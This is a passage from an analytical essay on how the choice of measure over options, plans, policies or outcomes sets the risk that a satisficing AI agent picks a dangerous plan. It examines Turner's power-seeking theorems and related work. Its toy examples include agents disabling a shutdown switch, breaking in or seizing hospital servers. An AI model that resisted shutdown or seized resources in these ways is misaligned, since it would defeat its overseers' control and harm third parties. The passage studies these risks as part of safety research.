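A simpler repair is to merge options whose differences don't matter and give each merged class equal weight. If start times don't matter, the 91 break-ins become one class and the risk returns to 1/10. The repair works here because we have already judged that start times are irrelevant. The results below show how much the risk depends on that judgement. They use the same hundred entries, with expected utilities of 90 for the break-in and four of the harmless plans, 80 for three others and 75 for the last two.

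| Differences that keep options apart | Number of classes | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every difference on the list | 100 | 91% |
| Everything except start time | 10 | 10% |
| Expected utility only | 3 | anywhere from 0% to 33% |
| Everything people care about, if each start time harms a different firm | 100 | 91% |

If plans are grouped only by the agent's utility, the break-in falls into the same class as the four harmless plans that also score 90. That class has a probability of 1/3, but the agent still needs a way to choose a plan within it. Choosing evenly among the five plans makes the risk 1/15, or about 7%. Choosing evenly among the class's 95 entries makes it about 32%, because the duplicates again raise the risk. Small changes in the scores can also change the risk. If the break-in scored 95 and all nine harmless plans scored 80, there would be two classes and the risk would be 1/2.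 Utility is a poor test here of which differences between plans matter, because the agent is only dangerous if its utility leaves out some of the harm that plans do.

The alternative is to separate options whenever they differ in something people care about, but the designer then has to know in advance what the threshold failed to capture. Suppose a designer lists ten plans and thinks the break-in is equivalent to a lawful query of the same database. That leaves nine classes, and choosing evenly among the classes and then within the shared one makes the risk 1/18, or about 6%. If the designer learns that the break-in is harmful and gives it its own class, the risk rises to 10%. Knowing this, the designer would do better to remove the break-in from the list, which reduces the risk to zero.

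Even knowing everything people care about does not determine the weights. Suppose the break-in destroys the records of whichever firm the customs office is processing at that minute. Each of the 91 start times now harms a different firm, and those firms care a great deal about which time is chosen. If every such difference creates a new class, the risk returns to 91%. It may well be sensible to decide that the victim's identity should not affect the weights, but that is a decision about how much probability to give to harm.

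### Redundant actions in reinforcement learning

Duplicates arise in practice in reinforcement learning, where a learner discovers by trial and error which actions earn reward. A popular family of methods adds a bonus for acting randomly, partly to keep the learner exploring. These methods measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the bonus favours any effect that many actions produce. If two of three actions lead to the same next state, a learner that chooses evenly among the actions reaches that state two times in three.

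Baram and colleagues rewarded randomness over transitions, meaning over the next states, instead. An action a that the learner takes with probability π(a) ordinarily earns a bonus of −log π(a). When each action has a definite result, their version is

**bonus = −log(π(a) + η(a))**

where η(a) is the total probability of the other actions that lead to the same next state. Redundant actions then count as one. If two actions have probability 1/4 each and share a result, each earns the bonus of a single action with probability 1/2. To find the redundant actions without predicting the next state, Baram and colleagues trained a model to guess the learner's action from the states before and after it.

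In their first test, a learner started in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid and had 100 steps to reach a goal in the top left. The list of actions contained "Right" n times. With 35 copies, an even choice among the actions would move the learner right 35 times out of 38. As the number of copies grew, a standard method called soft actor-critic stayed near the start, while the modified version reached the goal. Baram and colleagues also found that a related method improved performance on Atari games, in most cases after they had turned every pair of successive moves into a single action. In simulated robot control, the correction helped when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent. This fits the idea that redundancy mainly harms exploration, which learners depend on most when rewards are rare.

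Later work has developed the remedy: *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) identifies redundant actions by estimating their causal effect on the next state. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) illustrates the problem with a small example in which the randomness bonus leads to a bad choice. Half of the learner's first actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. Only a narrow range of actions earns the reward in the good state, while every action in the bad state leads to the same penalty. The learner can therefore act at random in the bad state without doing any worse, and the bonus for doing so makes that state look more attractive than it is.

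*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) trains language models to explore more while they reason. It rewards longer reasoning and penalizes returning too often to the same state. The states are abstractions of the text, so the researchers had to decide which pieces of reasoning count as the same.

Merging actions that lead to the same next state makes sense for exploration, because an agent learns little from a second route to the same state. It solves less of the problem for a satisficer, whose plans have many steps. Giving equal weight to final outcomes is a different choice with its own effect on the risk.

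### What counts as one option

According to *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, philosophers have written little about what an option is. Theories of choice usually start from a well-defined set of options. One exception is Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), which observes that expected utility can rank any proposition. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago ranks very high, but nobody ought to bring it about now, because it isn't among anyone's options.

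Hedden argues that something is an option for you only if you can do it and believe that you can, and that your options must depend entirely on your beliefs and desires. He concludes that your options are exactly the decisions you can now make. Schwarz, in *Newly published*, disagrees with accounts that identify options with intentions or acts of will, and doubts that any ordinary proposition can serve as an option.

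Hedden's account excludes impossible options but does not specify how to count the possible ones. Deciding to break in at 9:00 and deciding to break in at 9:01 are different decisions, and an agent may be able to make either. It may also be able to decide to break in and choose the time later. The count matters only when the agent chooses at random. Hedden does not need it, because he is concerned with the option that has the highest expected utility, and listing that option twice does not change which one it is.

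*What Are Our Options?* argues that which option is best depends on how broadly we describe the options, so the description matters even to a maximizer. For a satisficer, it can also change which options are acceptable. Suppose the agent could send the medicine through a port, either by waiting in the queue, with an expected utility of 30, or by disabling the port's inspection system, with an expected utility of 90. If "use the port" is a single option and the agent is equally likely to carry it out in either way, its expected utility is 60, which is below the threshold of 70. If the two ways are listed separately, disabling the inspection system becomes acceptable. With nine harmless plans already acceptable, the finer description raises the risk of sabotage from zero to 1/10.

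## Action sequences, policies and outcomes

An agent that moves at random will rarely reach a result that takes many correct steps. Suppose a result requires 20 correct moves in a row, the agent has two options for each move, and any wrong move ends the attempt. A random sequence of moves succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the agent instead picks a result from a list of 100 with equal probability, and then works out how to get there, it will pick this one with probability 1/100, however hard it is to reach.

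The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner illustrates the contrast with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player steers a character through a maze while avoiding ghosts. Random moves usually end the game early, because the character bumps into walls until a ghost catches it. If the agent instead picks a final state at random and plays to reach it, it will usually have to survive the first level, because most final states lie beyond that level. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models a death as a "game over" state that shows the final configuration of the maze. When Pac-Man is next to a ghost, moving towards it leads straight to such a state, while moving in other directions keeps thousands of long-run outcomes reachable.

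Turner accepts that random actions are mostly harmless, since they seldom get an agent through a bottleneck, a small set of preparatory steps that most goals require. If they often did, most actions would be useful for most goals. The same does not follow for random choice among plans, because an agent that selects an outcome at random then takes those preparatory steps deliberately. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) likens the two cases to turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

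Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that starts in a room with a ladder. Their agent picks a random screen from those that could be showing after 1,000 moves, then plays to reach it. It tends to leave the first room, because far more screens are possible outside. At one point they suppose that climbing down the ladder is the only one of the five possible first moves that isn't fatal. An agent that picks its first move at random then dies four times in five, but an agent heading for a random final screen will usually take the ladder. This assumes the agent can find its way to the screen it has picked. They note that DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too little to get out of the first room, no matter which items in the game earn it a reward.

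### A tree with nine outcomes

Suppose an agent in a small decision tree has done enough work to meet its target, and its operators are about to switch it off. If it goes left, it lets them, and the tree ends in shutdown. If it goes right, it disables the switch and then makes three more choices between left and right, which lead to eight outcomes, numbered 1 to 8 from left to right. Shutdown and outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 5 are acceptable. Disabling the switch does serious harm, so the risk is the chance that the agent goes right at the first choice.

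If every acceptable outcome gets equal weight, the risk is 4/5, because four of the five lie on the right. An agent that picks a destination and then plans a route to it works this way.

A planner could instead write down four moves in advance. There are 2⁴ = 16 strings of four lefts and rights. All eight strings that begin with left are acceptable, because the first move shuts the agent down and the later moves do nothing. Of the eight that begin with right, four reach an acceptable outcome. So 12 strings are acceptable, 4 of those go right, and the risk is 1/3. A program that generates random strings of a fixed length, simulates them, and carries out the first one that reaches the threshold would have this risk. If strings could end at shutdown instead of being padded with moves that do nothing, only one string would lead there, and the risk would be 4/5 again.

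A complete policy specifies a move at every decision point. The tree has one decision point at the start and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 on the right, so there are 2⁸ = 256 policies. The 128 that go left at the start are all acceptable, and they differ only in the seven moves that the agent never gets to make. Of the 128 that go right, 16 lead to each of the eight outcomes, so 64 lead to the four acceptable ones. The risk is 64/192, or 1/3 again. A program that fills in a table of moves at random and tests the resulting behaviour would have this risk. If we merged all policies that behave identically, shutdown would count once and the risk would return to 4/5.

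Finally, the agent could decide one move at a time and choose with equal probability among the moves that keep an acceptable outcome reachable. Both first moves keep one reachable, so the risk is 1/2. Some text generators work similarly when their output must follow a strict format. At each step they exclude the symbols that cannot lead to valid text and sample from the rest, though usually not with equal probabilities.

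| What the agent treats evenly | Acceptable items | Acceptable items that go right | Risk | Similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 5 | 4 | 4/5 | Picks a destination, then plans a route |
| Four-move strings | 12 | 4 | 1/3 | Tests random strings of moves |
| Complete policies | 192 | 64 | 1/3 | Tests random tables of moves |
| Available moves at each step | – | – | 1/2 | Excludes dead ends as it goes |

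No fixed reference measure can reproduce the step-by-step rule. When all five outcomes are acceptable, the rule gives shutdown a probability of 1/2 and outcome 1 a probability of 1/16, because reaching outcome 1 takes four even choices. If outcomes 2, 3 and 5 fell below the threshold, only one move would remain open at each later step, and outcome 1 would be as likely as shutdown. The odds between two options therefore depend on which other options are acceptable, which violates Luce's axiom. The rule also favours isolated outcomes. Outcome 5 has no acceptable neighbours on its side of the tree, so its probability is 1/4, four times that of outcome 1.

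### Why strings and policies agree here

Strings and policies give the same risk in this tree because choosing either at random amounts to deciding every move by a fair coin. Before the threshold is applied, shutdown has probability 1/2 and each outcome on the right has probability 1/16. The acceptable outcomes on the right total 4/16, or 12/16 with shutdown included, so the risk is 4/16 divided by 12/16, which is 1/3.

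Choosing at random among action sequences and choosing at random among policies can carry different risks when an agent returns to the same situation. Suppose an agent stands outside a locked store for four minutes and can either wait or break in during each minute, and that every plan is acceptable. Of the 16 possible action sequences, 15 include a break-in. Turner, Smith and colleagues define a policy as one action for each state, regardless of the time. If "outside the store" is a single state, the agent either breaks in at once or waits all four minutes, so half of the policies include a break-in. If the time is part of the state, the agent makes four separate decisions outside the store, and the share rises to 15/16. Giving policies equal weight therefore requires deciding which situations count as different states.

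We can generalize the tree by letting the right branch contain *d* further choices and *a* acceptable outcomes. The risk is then *a*/(*a* + 1) if outcomes get equal weight, *a*/(*a* + 2ᵈ) if strings or policies get equal weight, and 1/2 for step-by-step choice.

| Further choices on the right | Acceptable outcomes on the right | Equal weight on outcomes | Equal weight on strings or policies | Step by step |
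|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| 20 | 524,288 (half of them) | 99.9998% | 33% | 50% |
| 20 | 4 | 80% | 0.0004% | 50% |

With equal weight on outcomes, the risk depends on the number of acceptable outcomes on the right, while with equal weight on strings or policies it depends on the share of the right branch that is acceptable. A critic might point out that an agent has vastly more acceptable futures if it stays switched on, which is a strong argument against an agent that picks its outcome at random. With equal weight on strings or policies, however, the risk in this kind of tree can never exceed 1/2, because even a right branch whose outcomes are all acceptable only matches the weight of the left branch.

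### Several routes to one outcome

Each outcome in the tree has only one route. In most real settings, an agent can reach the same outcome by several routes, so weighting routes equally differs from weighting outcomes equally, even without padding. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* by comparing two kinds of learning system.

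The first kind is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for acting randomly. If the reward depends only on the final result, an ideal learner of this kind gives equal probability to all routes whose results earn the same reward. The probability of a result is the sum of the probabilities of its routes, so among results with the same reward, those with more routes are more likely. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) gives the probability of a result x as proportional to n(x) × R(x), where n(x) is the number of routes to x and R(x) is a positive reward.

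Deleu and colleagues give the example of a learner that builds small molecules from fragments. Three molecules are possible, and the learner can make one of them by adding its fragments in either order. If all three earn the same reward, the learner makes that molecule with probability 1/2 and each of the other two with probability 1/4.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, avoid the bias towards results with many routes. Their training assigns a flow to every move, somewhat like water in pipes. The flow out of each final result must match its reward, and at every intermediate state the flow in must equal the flow out. The system then picks each move with a probability proportional to its flow. In the molecule example, the two routes to the same molecule share one unit of flow, so each of the three molecules has a probability of 1/3. In the shutdown tree, if each acceptable outcome has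 a reward of one and the others have zero, one unit flows left and four flow right, so the agent goes right with probability 4/5.

*Trajectory balance* (2022) notes that the number of routes to a result can grow exponentially with the length of the routes. Suppose an agent has one dangerous plan with ten steps that it can carry out in any order, and one harmless plan whose ten steps must follow a fixed order. The dangerous plan has 10! = 3,628,800 routes and the harmless one has a single route. The risk of choosing the dangerous plan is 99.99997% if the agent gives equal weight to each route, but 50% if it gives equal weight to each outcome. Redundant actions cause the same bias, though no single action is redundant here.

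A designer can remove the bias by adding a term to the reward, which shifts equal weight from routes to outcomes without replacing the learning method. Deleu and colleagues prove that if the reward for each route includes a suitable penalty, maximum-entropy learning gives every outcome the same probability as a GFlowNet would. In the molecule example, the penalty halves the weight of each of the two routes, so together they count as one.

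### Random walks that weight whole paths equally

Physicists have studied a similar distinction in random walks, where a walker moves around a network of linked points, or nodes. In an ordinary random walk, the walker chooses evenly among the neighbours of its current node. In *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008) proposed a different walk, in which all paths with the same length, start and end are equally likely. They called it the maximal entropy random walk because it makes whole paths as unpredictable as the network allows.

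The two differ even in a simple example, a room with a balcony. Each minute, a walker in the room either stays there or steps out, and a walker on the balcony must come back in. When in the room, the ordinary walker steps out with probability 1/2. If it starts in the room, then over two minutes it stays there throughout with probability 1/4, and goes out and comes back with probability 1/2, although both paths start and end in the room.

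To weight paths equally, we have to count what can follow each move. There are 144 possible paths of ten moves that start in the room. Of these, 89 begin by staying and 55 by stepping out, since the balcony restricts the next move. A walker that picks one of the 144 paths at random therefore stays first with probability 89/144, or about 0.618. Burda and colleagues give the general rule for walks that continue indefinitely:

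**probability of moving from i to a neighbour j = ψⱼ / (λ × ψᵢ)**

Each additional step multiplies the number of paths by λ, and ψⱼ measures how many long paths begin at j compared with other nodes. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which nodes are linked, and ψ is the corresponding eigenvector. In the room, λ is about 1.618, and the probability of staying is again about 0.618. Over two minutes, staying throughout now has the same probability as going out and back, about 0.382.

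If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, the two walks are identical. The main result of Burda and colleagues is that small irregularities can make the walks behave very differently. They took a square grid of 40 by 40 nodes, with opposite edges joined, and removed a small fraction of the links at random. In the long run, an ordinary walker visits a node with a missing link three-quarters as often as an intact one. But as more links are removed, the maximal entropy walker concentrates in one nearly circular region without defects, where it spends most of its time. Burda and colleagues argue that on a sufficiently large grid this happens for any fraction of missing links, however small. The radius of the region grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the grid's width, so the region is a tiny part of a very large grid.

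They find the same effect on a long ladder with some rungs missing, where the maximal entropy walker settles on the longest intact stretch. They estimate that if a tenth of 500 rungs are missing, that stretch is about 37 rungs long. An ordinary walker would spend about 8% of its time there. The maximal entropy walker may take a while to reach it, because it first lingers in one fairly large intact region after another.

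Each missing link removes only a few moves, but every path that passes nearby loses them, and the losses multiply over a long walk. An agent that gives equal weight to long plans would therefore tend to avoid places with slightly fewer moves. Shutdown is an extreme case because it leaves no real choices. The maximal entropy walk has no goal or threshold, so this tendency comes entirely from the choice of measure.

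*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated agents built on a related principle. The agents received no reward for completing tasks but maximized the long-run unpredictability of their own paths, with less weight on the distant future. In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms with a food source in each. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died if it ran out. An agent that moved at random died before it had seen much of the space. The agent that maximized unpredictability stored energy, visited all four rooms, and headed almost directly for food when its energy was low. It avoided death because a dead agent has only one possible action forever, which makes its path predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that in open space with few constraints, the same objective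 produces an ordinary random walk.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that such agents appear to have goals because keeping many future paths open limits their tendency to act as randomly as possible at each step.

How strongly path weighting favours survival depends on whether an agent is still counted as having actions after it dies or is switched off. In the shutdown tree, equal weight on acceptable paths gives a risk of 4/5 if shutdown ends the path. If the designer's software still records a meaningless left or right for each of the three remaining steps, eight paths lead to shutdown and the risk is 1/3. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that an agent no longer prefers states with many actions if its randomness is measured relative to an even choice among the available actions. The corresponding change in the tree is to weight each path by its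 probability under random moves, which also gives 1/3.

### Necessary steps and helpful steps

When every acceptable plan includes a dangerous step, the risk is 1 whether actions, policies or outcomes have equal weight. If the step only raises the chance of success, the risk depends on which of the three has equal weight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this weaker kind of claim in the passage that Turner, Smith and colleagues quote, where he says only that achieving instrumental goals makes an agent more likely to succeed, whichever of many different final aims it has. A maximizer takes a helpful step whenever it improves the odds at all, unless something better rules it out, but a satisficer may already have acceptable plans without it.

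An agent might have ten basic plans for finishing a large computation on time, with success chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The agent cares only about success, so a plan's expected utility is its chance of success. It can add a dangerous step to any plan by taking over a hospital's servers, which halves the chance of failure. This would raise a plan's chance of success from 75% to 87.5%, for example. With and without the dangerous step, there are 20 plans, and a maximizer would choose the best basic plan with the dangerous step added, for a success chance of 97.5%.

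The table below gives the risk for a satisficer under three measures. Under the first, all 20 plans have equal weight. Under the second, each of the 100 ways to take over the servers counts as a separate plan. Under the third, the agent generates moves at random. Taking over the servers requires choosing correctly between two moves ten times, so adding a takeover to a plan divides its weight by 1,024.

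| Required chance of success | Acceptable without the step | Acceptable with the step | Equal weight per plan | 100 versions of the step | Ten correct random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 50% | 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 20% | 8 | 10 | 56% | 99.2% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 67% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
| 90% | 1 | 2 | 67% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
| 96% | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 90% changes the risk modestly under each measure, while switching between measures changes it from almost zero to nearly 100%. Above 95%, every acceptable plan includes taking over the servers, so the risk is 100% under all three measures. Suppose instead that an agent first decides whether to take over the servers, giving each choice equal probability if both leave an acceptable plan. Its risk is then 50% for thresholds up to 95% and 100% above that.

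A demanding goal can therefore turn a helpful step into a necessary one. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has claimed that most plans that achieve a sufficiently hard goal would be dangerous. This could be true either because no safe plan reaches the threshold or because safe plans exist but have little weight under the chosen measure. To establish the first, a critic has to rule out every safe alternative. At a threshold of 90%, only one acceptable plan in the example avoids the dangerous step, but because that plan exists, the risk can be anywhere from 0.19% to 99.5%, depending on the measure.

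## What the power-seeking theorems count

Alexander Turner's theorem about satisficers also depends on the measure, even though it holds for every utility function and every threshold. Turner proves that for most variants of a utility function, a satisficer is at least as likely to pick from a larger set of outcomes as from a smaller one. An agent that stays switched on and gathers resources can usually bring about more outcomes than one that doesn't, so he concludes that satisficers tend to seek power. But "most" here refers to a count of goals, while the satisficer chooses according to a count of options, and both counts depend on how we describe the outcomes.

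### The premises

Suppose that there are finitely many possible outcomes. An outcome lottery gives each of them a probability, such as an even chance of an apple or a banana. Let C be a finite set of lotteries that the agent can bring about. Turner's satisficer is a uniformly random satisficer whose options are these lotteries. Its chance of choosing something from a set X is therefore

**number of acceptable lotteries in X / number of acceptable lotteries in C**

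or zero if nothing is acceptable. This is the same kind of ratio as the risk formula, with a reference measure that counts every available lottery once. Two policies that produce the same lottery count as one. In the shutdown tree, this satisficer would disable the switch with probability 4/5.

A permutation rearranges the labels of the outcomes. When we apply one to a utility function, the outcomes get the same utilities in a different order. The orbit of a utility function is the set of all functions we can get this way. If three outcomes have three different utilities, the orbit has six members.

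The theorem also requires a precise definition of when one set of lotteries is larger than another. Set B contains a copy of set A if swapping some pairs of outcomes turns every lottery in A into a lottery in B. B contains n copies of A if n such sets of swaps each produce a copy and leave the other copies unchanged. Each set of swaps must also leave C as a whole unchanged.

In Turner's main example, a robot chooses between a cherry, an apple and a banana. A is the set containing only the cherry, and B is the set containing the apple and the banana. Swapping the cherry and the apple turns A into the set containing only the apple and doesn't affect the banana. Swapping the cherry and the banana turns A into the set containing only the banana and doesn't affect the apple. B therefore contains two copies of A.

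The theorem does not apply just because B has more members than A. Suppose B instead contains two gambles, one with a 30% chance of an apple and a 70% chance of a banana, and the other with the chances reversed. B still has two members to A's one, but no relabelling turns a certain cherry into a gamble, so B contains no copy of A, as the theorem requires.

### Why the proof works

The proof uses two properties of the satisficer. The first is invariance, meaning that if we relabel the options and their utilities together, the chances of being picked are relabeled in the same way. For example, the satisficer is as likely to pick a cherry with a utility of 10 as it would be to pick an apple if the two exchanged utilities. The second is monotonicity, meaning that adding options to a set X never lowers the chance that the choice comes from X.

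Suppose that some utility function makes A strictly more likely than B. Take an exchange that turns A into a copy inside B, and apply it to the utilities. Then

**chance of B after ≥ chance of A before > chance of B before ≥ chance of A after**

By invariance, the copy inside B now has the chance that A had before. By monotonicity, B is at least as likely as the copy, which gives the first inequality. The last inequality holds because A now has the chance that the copy had before, and the copy is part of B. So under the exchanged utility function, B is strictly more likely than A.

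With n copies, every utility function that favours A gives n others in its orbit that favour B. These are all different, because each exchange leaves the other copies unchanged. So at most one relabelling in n + 1 favours A, and in the rest B is at least as likely as A.

### Six ways to value three fruits

Let the utilities be 10, 5 and 0, and let the threshold be 5, so that two fruits are always acceptable.

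| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Acceptable | Chance of cherry | Chance of apple or banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Cherry, apple | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry, apple | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Cherry, banana | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry, banana | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple, banana | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple, banana | 0 | 1 |

Two assignments favour the larger set, none favours the cherry, and four are ties. If we raise the threshold to 10, only one fruit is acceptable, and two of the six assignments favour the cherry, which is the largest share the theorem allows. If we lower the threshold to 0, the robot takes an apple or a banana with probability 2/3 under every assignment.

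None of this gives the probability that a particular agent seeks power. A robot built with the utilities in the first row takes the cherry half the time, regardless of the other five rows. To get an overall probability from the table, we need a distribution over goals. If all six assignments are equally likely, the overall probability of taking the cherry is 1/3, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are equally likely.

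The larger set B contains outcomes that the agent can reach only if it stays active or gains power. Some of these may be harmless, so B also differs from the dangerous set D. Turner adds the assumption that most outcomes in B are bad when he argues that for every way things could go right, there are at least n ways they could go wrong.

### Extending the theorem to other agents

Turner and Tadepalli replace the utility function with any parameter that steers an agent's decisions. They call a decision procedure retargetable from A to B if permuting the parameter can turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then within each orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. The result covers maximizers, minimizers, satisficers and any other procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities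 of the outcomes.

Quantilizers are a partial exception, because they also depend on a base distribution. Turner says the result covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and conjectures that it extends to other base distributions that give B enough probability. A distribution based on human behaviour may meet neither condition.

The parameter does not have to describe a goal. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a number from 1 to 6 controls an agent, which chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B. But if an engineer replaced setting 1 with ten settings that also choose A, ten of the fifteen settings would lead to A.

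The choice of parameter also matters in Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of the game Montezuma's Revenge. If an agent earns a separate reward for each possible screen after 1,000 moves, the guaranteed ratio of reward functions that favour leaving the first room to those that favour staying is very large. It is about the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't. They also consider a smaller set of goals for the same game, in which the reward depends only on which items the agent holds at the end and the agent can explore three more rooms. They can then exchange only the values of items, such as the key in the first room and a sword further on, so the argument guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying.

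The count also depends on whether the agent chooses between actions or final outcomes. If it picks its first move by comparing rewards for the five possible moves, four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four moves as favour climbing down the ladder, even when the ladder is the only way to survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful.

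### Three kinds of cherry

Suppose the robot can choose among three varieties of cherry, and we treat each as a separate outcome. The cherries now outnumber the other fruits three to two. Swapping the apple with one variety and the banana with another turns the set of apple and banana, which used to be the larger set, into part of the cherry set, so the theorem now favours cherries.

If two of the five outcomes are acceptable, there are ten possible pairs. Three pairs are two cherries, one is the apple and the banana, and six are a cherry and another fruit. Cherries are therefore more likely than the other fruits in 30% of relabellings and less likely in 10%.

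These relabellings include goals that value one variety of cherry and not another. We could keep only the six original goals, which treat all cherries alike, while the satisficer still counts each variety as a separate option. The robot would then take a cherry with probability 3/4 whenever cherries and one other fruit are acceptable.

| How we describe the choice | Cherry more likely | Other fruit more likely | Equally likely |
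|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of cherry | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Three kinds, any goals | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Three kinds, goals that ignore variety | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The last row also describes a robot with one kind of cherry and a reference measure that gives the cherry three times the weight of an apple or a banana. Invariance fails for this robot, because exchanging the utilities of a cherry and an apple doesn't exchange their weights. When two fruits are acceptable, giving the cherry any more weight than an apple or a banana produces this row, because it breaks the four ties.

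A maximizer whose goals ignore variety still takes a cherry in two assignments out of six, however many varieties we list.

### Does approximate symmetry suffice?

Turner grants that the required symmetries often don't hold exactly, but argues that they don't have to, because agents would still tend to stay alive after a little irregular randomness was added to their environment. He also holds that the difference in size is real, because a powerful agent can make more things happen. In one of his toy examples, n is 10¹⁸².

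This reply is convincing for small changes in weight. Suppose shutdown is one of 1,000 outcomes, and the threshold always leaves 100 of them acceptable. Shutdown is then acceptable in only 10% of relabellings. Even in those, it is more likely than the other 99 acceptable outcomes combined only if its weight is more than 99 times the weight of each. The result with three fruits was fragile because there were so few of them.

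Splitting an outcome can change the count much more. If the agent can choose among 10,000 harmless ways to be shut down, and each counts as a separate outcome, the average chance of shutdown across all relabellings is 10,000/10,999, or about 91%. Whether staying active opens more outcomes therefore depends on the rule for when two outcomes are the same, and Turner's theorem takes the list of outcomes as given.

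Turner's intuition is easier to defend if the agent cannot choose which of the 10,000 versions occurs. The world can go on in countless ways after a shutdown, but an agent with no control over them still has only one shutdown lottery. The intuition still holds in this case, although the theorem no longer applies, because a lottery over 10,000 outcomes is not a copy of a single guaranteed outcome. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many different results the agent can bring about before it is switched off, such as by leaving a message, finishing a file or choosing the time of the shutdown.

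Turner gives his own example in which the number of actions leading to each outcome breaks the symmetry. A learner has a trillion possible actions. Two lead to chocolate, and the rest are split evenly between candy and a hug. If the learner finds rewards by trial and error, it is extremely unlikely ever to try the chocolate, whatever the reward for it, so in practice training cannot be retargeted towards chocolate. With unlimited training, the learner would find the best result, and the theorem would apply again.

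Turner also suggests ways for designers to avoid the theorem's conclusion. One is to use a decision procedure with a built-in bias towards the smaller set, such as imitating people who don't seek power. This violates invariance by design. But imitation restricts what the agent can do. He points out that it can be hard to get a perfect imitator to do a backflip if you can't do one yourself.

A safe distribution may also become unsafe once we condition on success. Turner warns that people would probably rerun a quantilizer until it did something interesting. If 99% of its plans do nothing interesting, 0.1% are interesting and safe, and 0.9% are interesting and dangerous, a single draw is dangerous less than 1% of the time. But someone who keeps drawing until something interesting happens gets a dangerous plan 90% of the time.

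### Gallow on choices and later choices

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what an agent with randomly sampled desires would do. Gallow gives each possible world (a complete way things could turn out) an independent random value with the same average. Gallow considers this a natural probability distribution over desires, but knows of no natural one over the decisions an agent might face. The results therefore mostly hold for a given decision, and applying them to a real agent requires specifying which decisions it is likely to face.

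Gallow proves that, in a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either act, however many consequences each might have. This supports the point that shutdown does not become more attractive when we list more versions of it that the agent can't control.

With three or more acts, those that leave less to chance are more likely to be best, if the random values follow a normal distribution. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over many worlds, so it is less likely to be extreme, and the best act usually has an extreme value. Even so, with n acts, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25% for three acts. This minimum assumes that a description of a world includes which act the agent chose, so the agent may care about the choice itself. Gallow notes that many formal studies of power-seeking,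 including earlier work by Turner and colleagues, leave this information out.

The bias changes for a satisficer with a low threshold. A gamble is then more likely to be acceptable than a certain outcome, because averages tend to stay near the middle.

Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent can have one of ten prizes, which become available on successive days. Each day it must take that day's prize or wait, and if it reaches the last day it must take the last prize. If the prizes have independent random values, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10. But this result too depends on how finely the prizes are divided. If the first prize comes in three versions and the agent can choose among them, there are twelve prizes and the probability of waiting falls to 9/12. An agent that picked a complete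 policy at random, with a take-or-wait decision for every day, would take the first prize half the time.

An option that leaves an agent more choices later can still make it less likely to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If there are at most nine rounds, the agent has ten plans, from playing no rounds to playing all nine, and nine of the ten begin with a round of roulette. An agent that chooses among the ten plans with equal probability has a 90% chance of starting to play and about a 50% chance of dying.

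Gallow also questions whether getting rid of humans would leave an agent with more choices, since other deliberating agents tend to make it face more decisions. If the agent would have fewer choices without humans, counting later choices would favour keeping them around. This is an objection to Turner's premise about which set is larger, and it requires an argument about the world rather than about permutations.

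### Thorstad's Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad used the splitting problem to object to the earlier theorem on optimal agents. In the environment he discusses, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, whereas shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself. The theorem therefore implies that most reward functions favour the rooms.

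Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of everything the rooms offer, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there.

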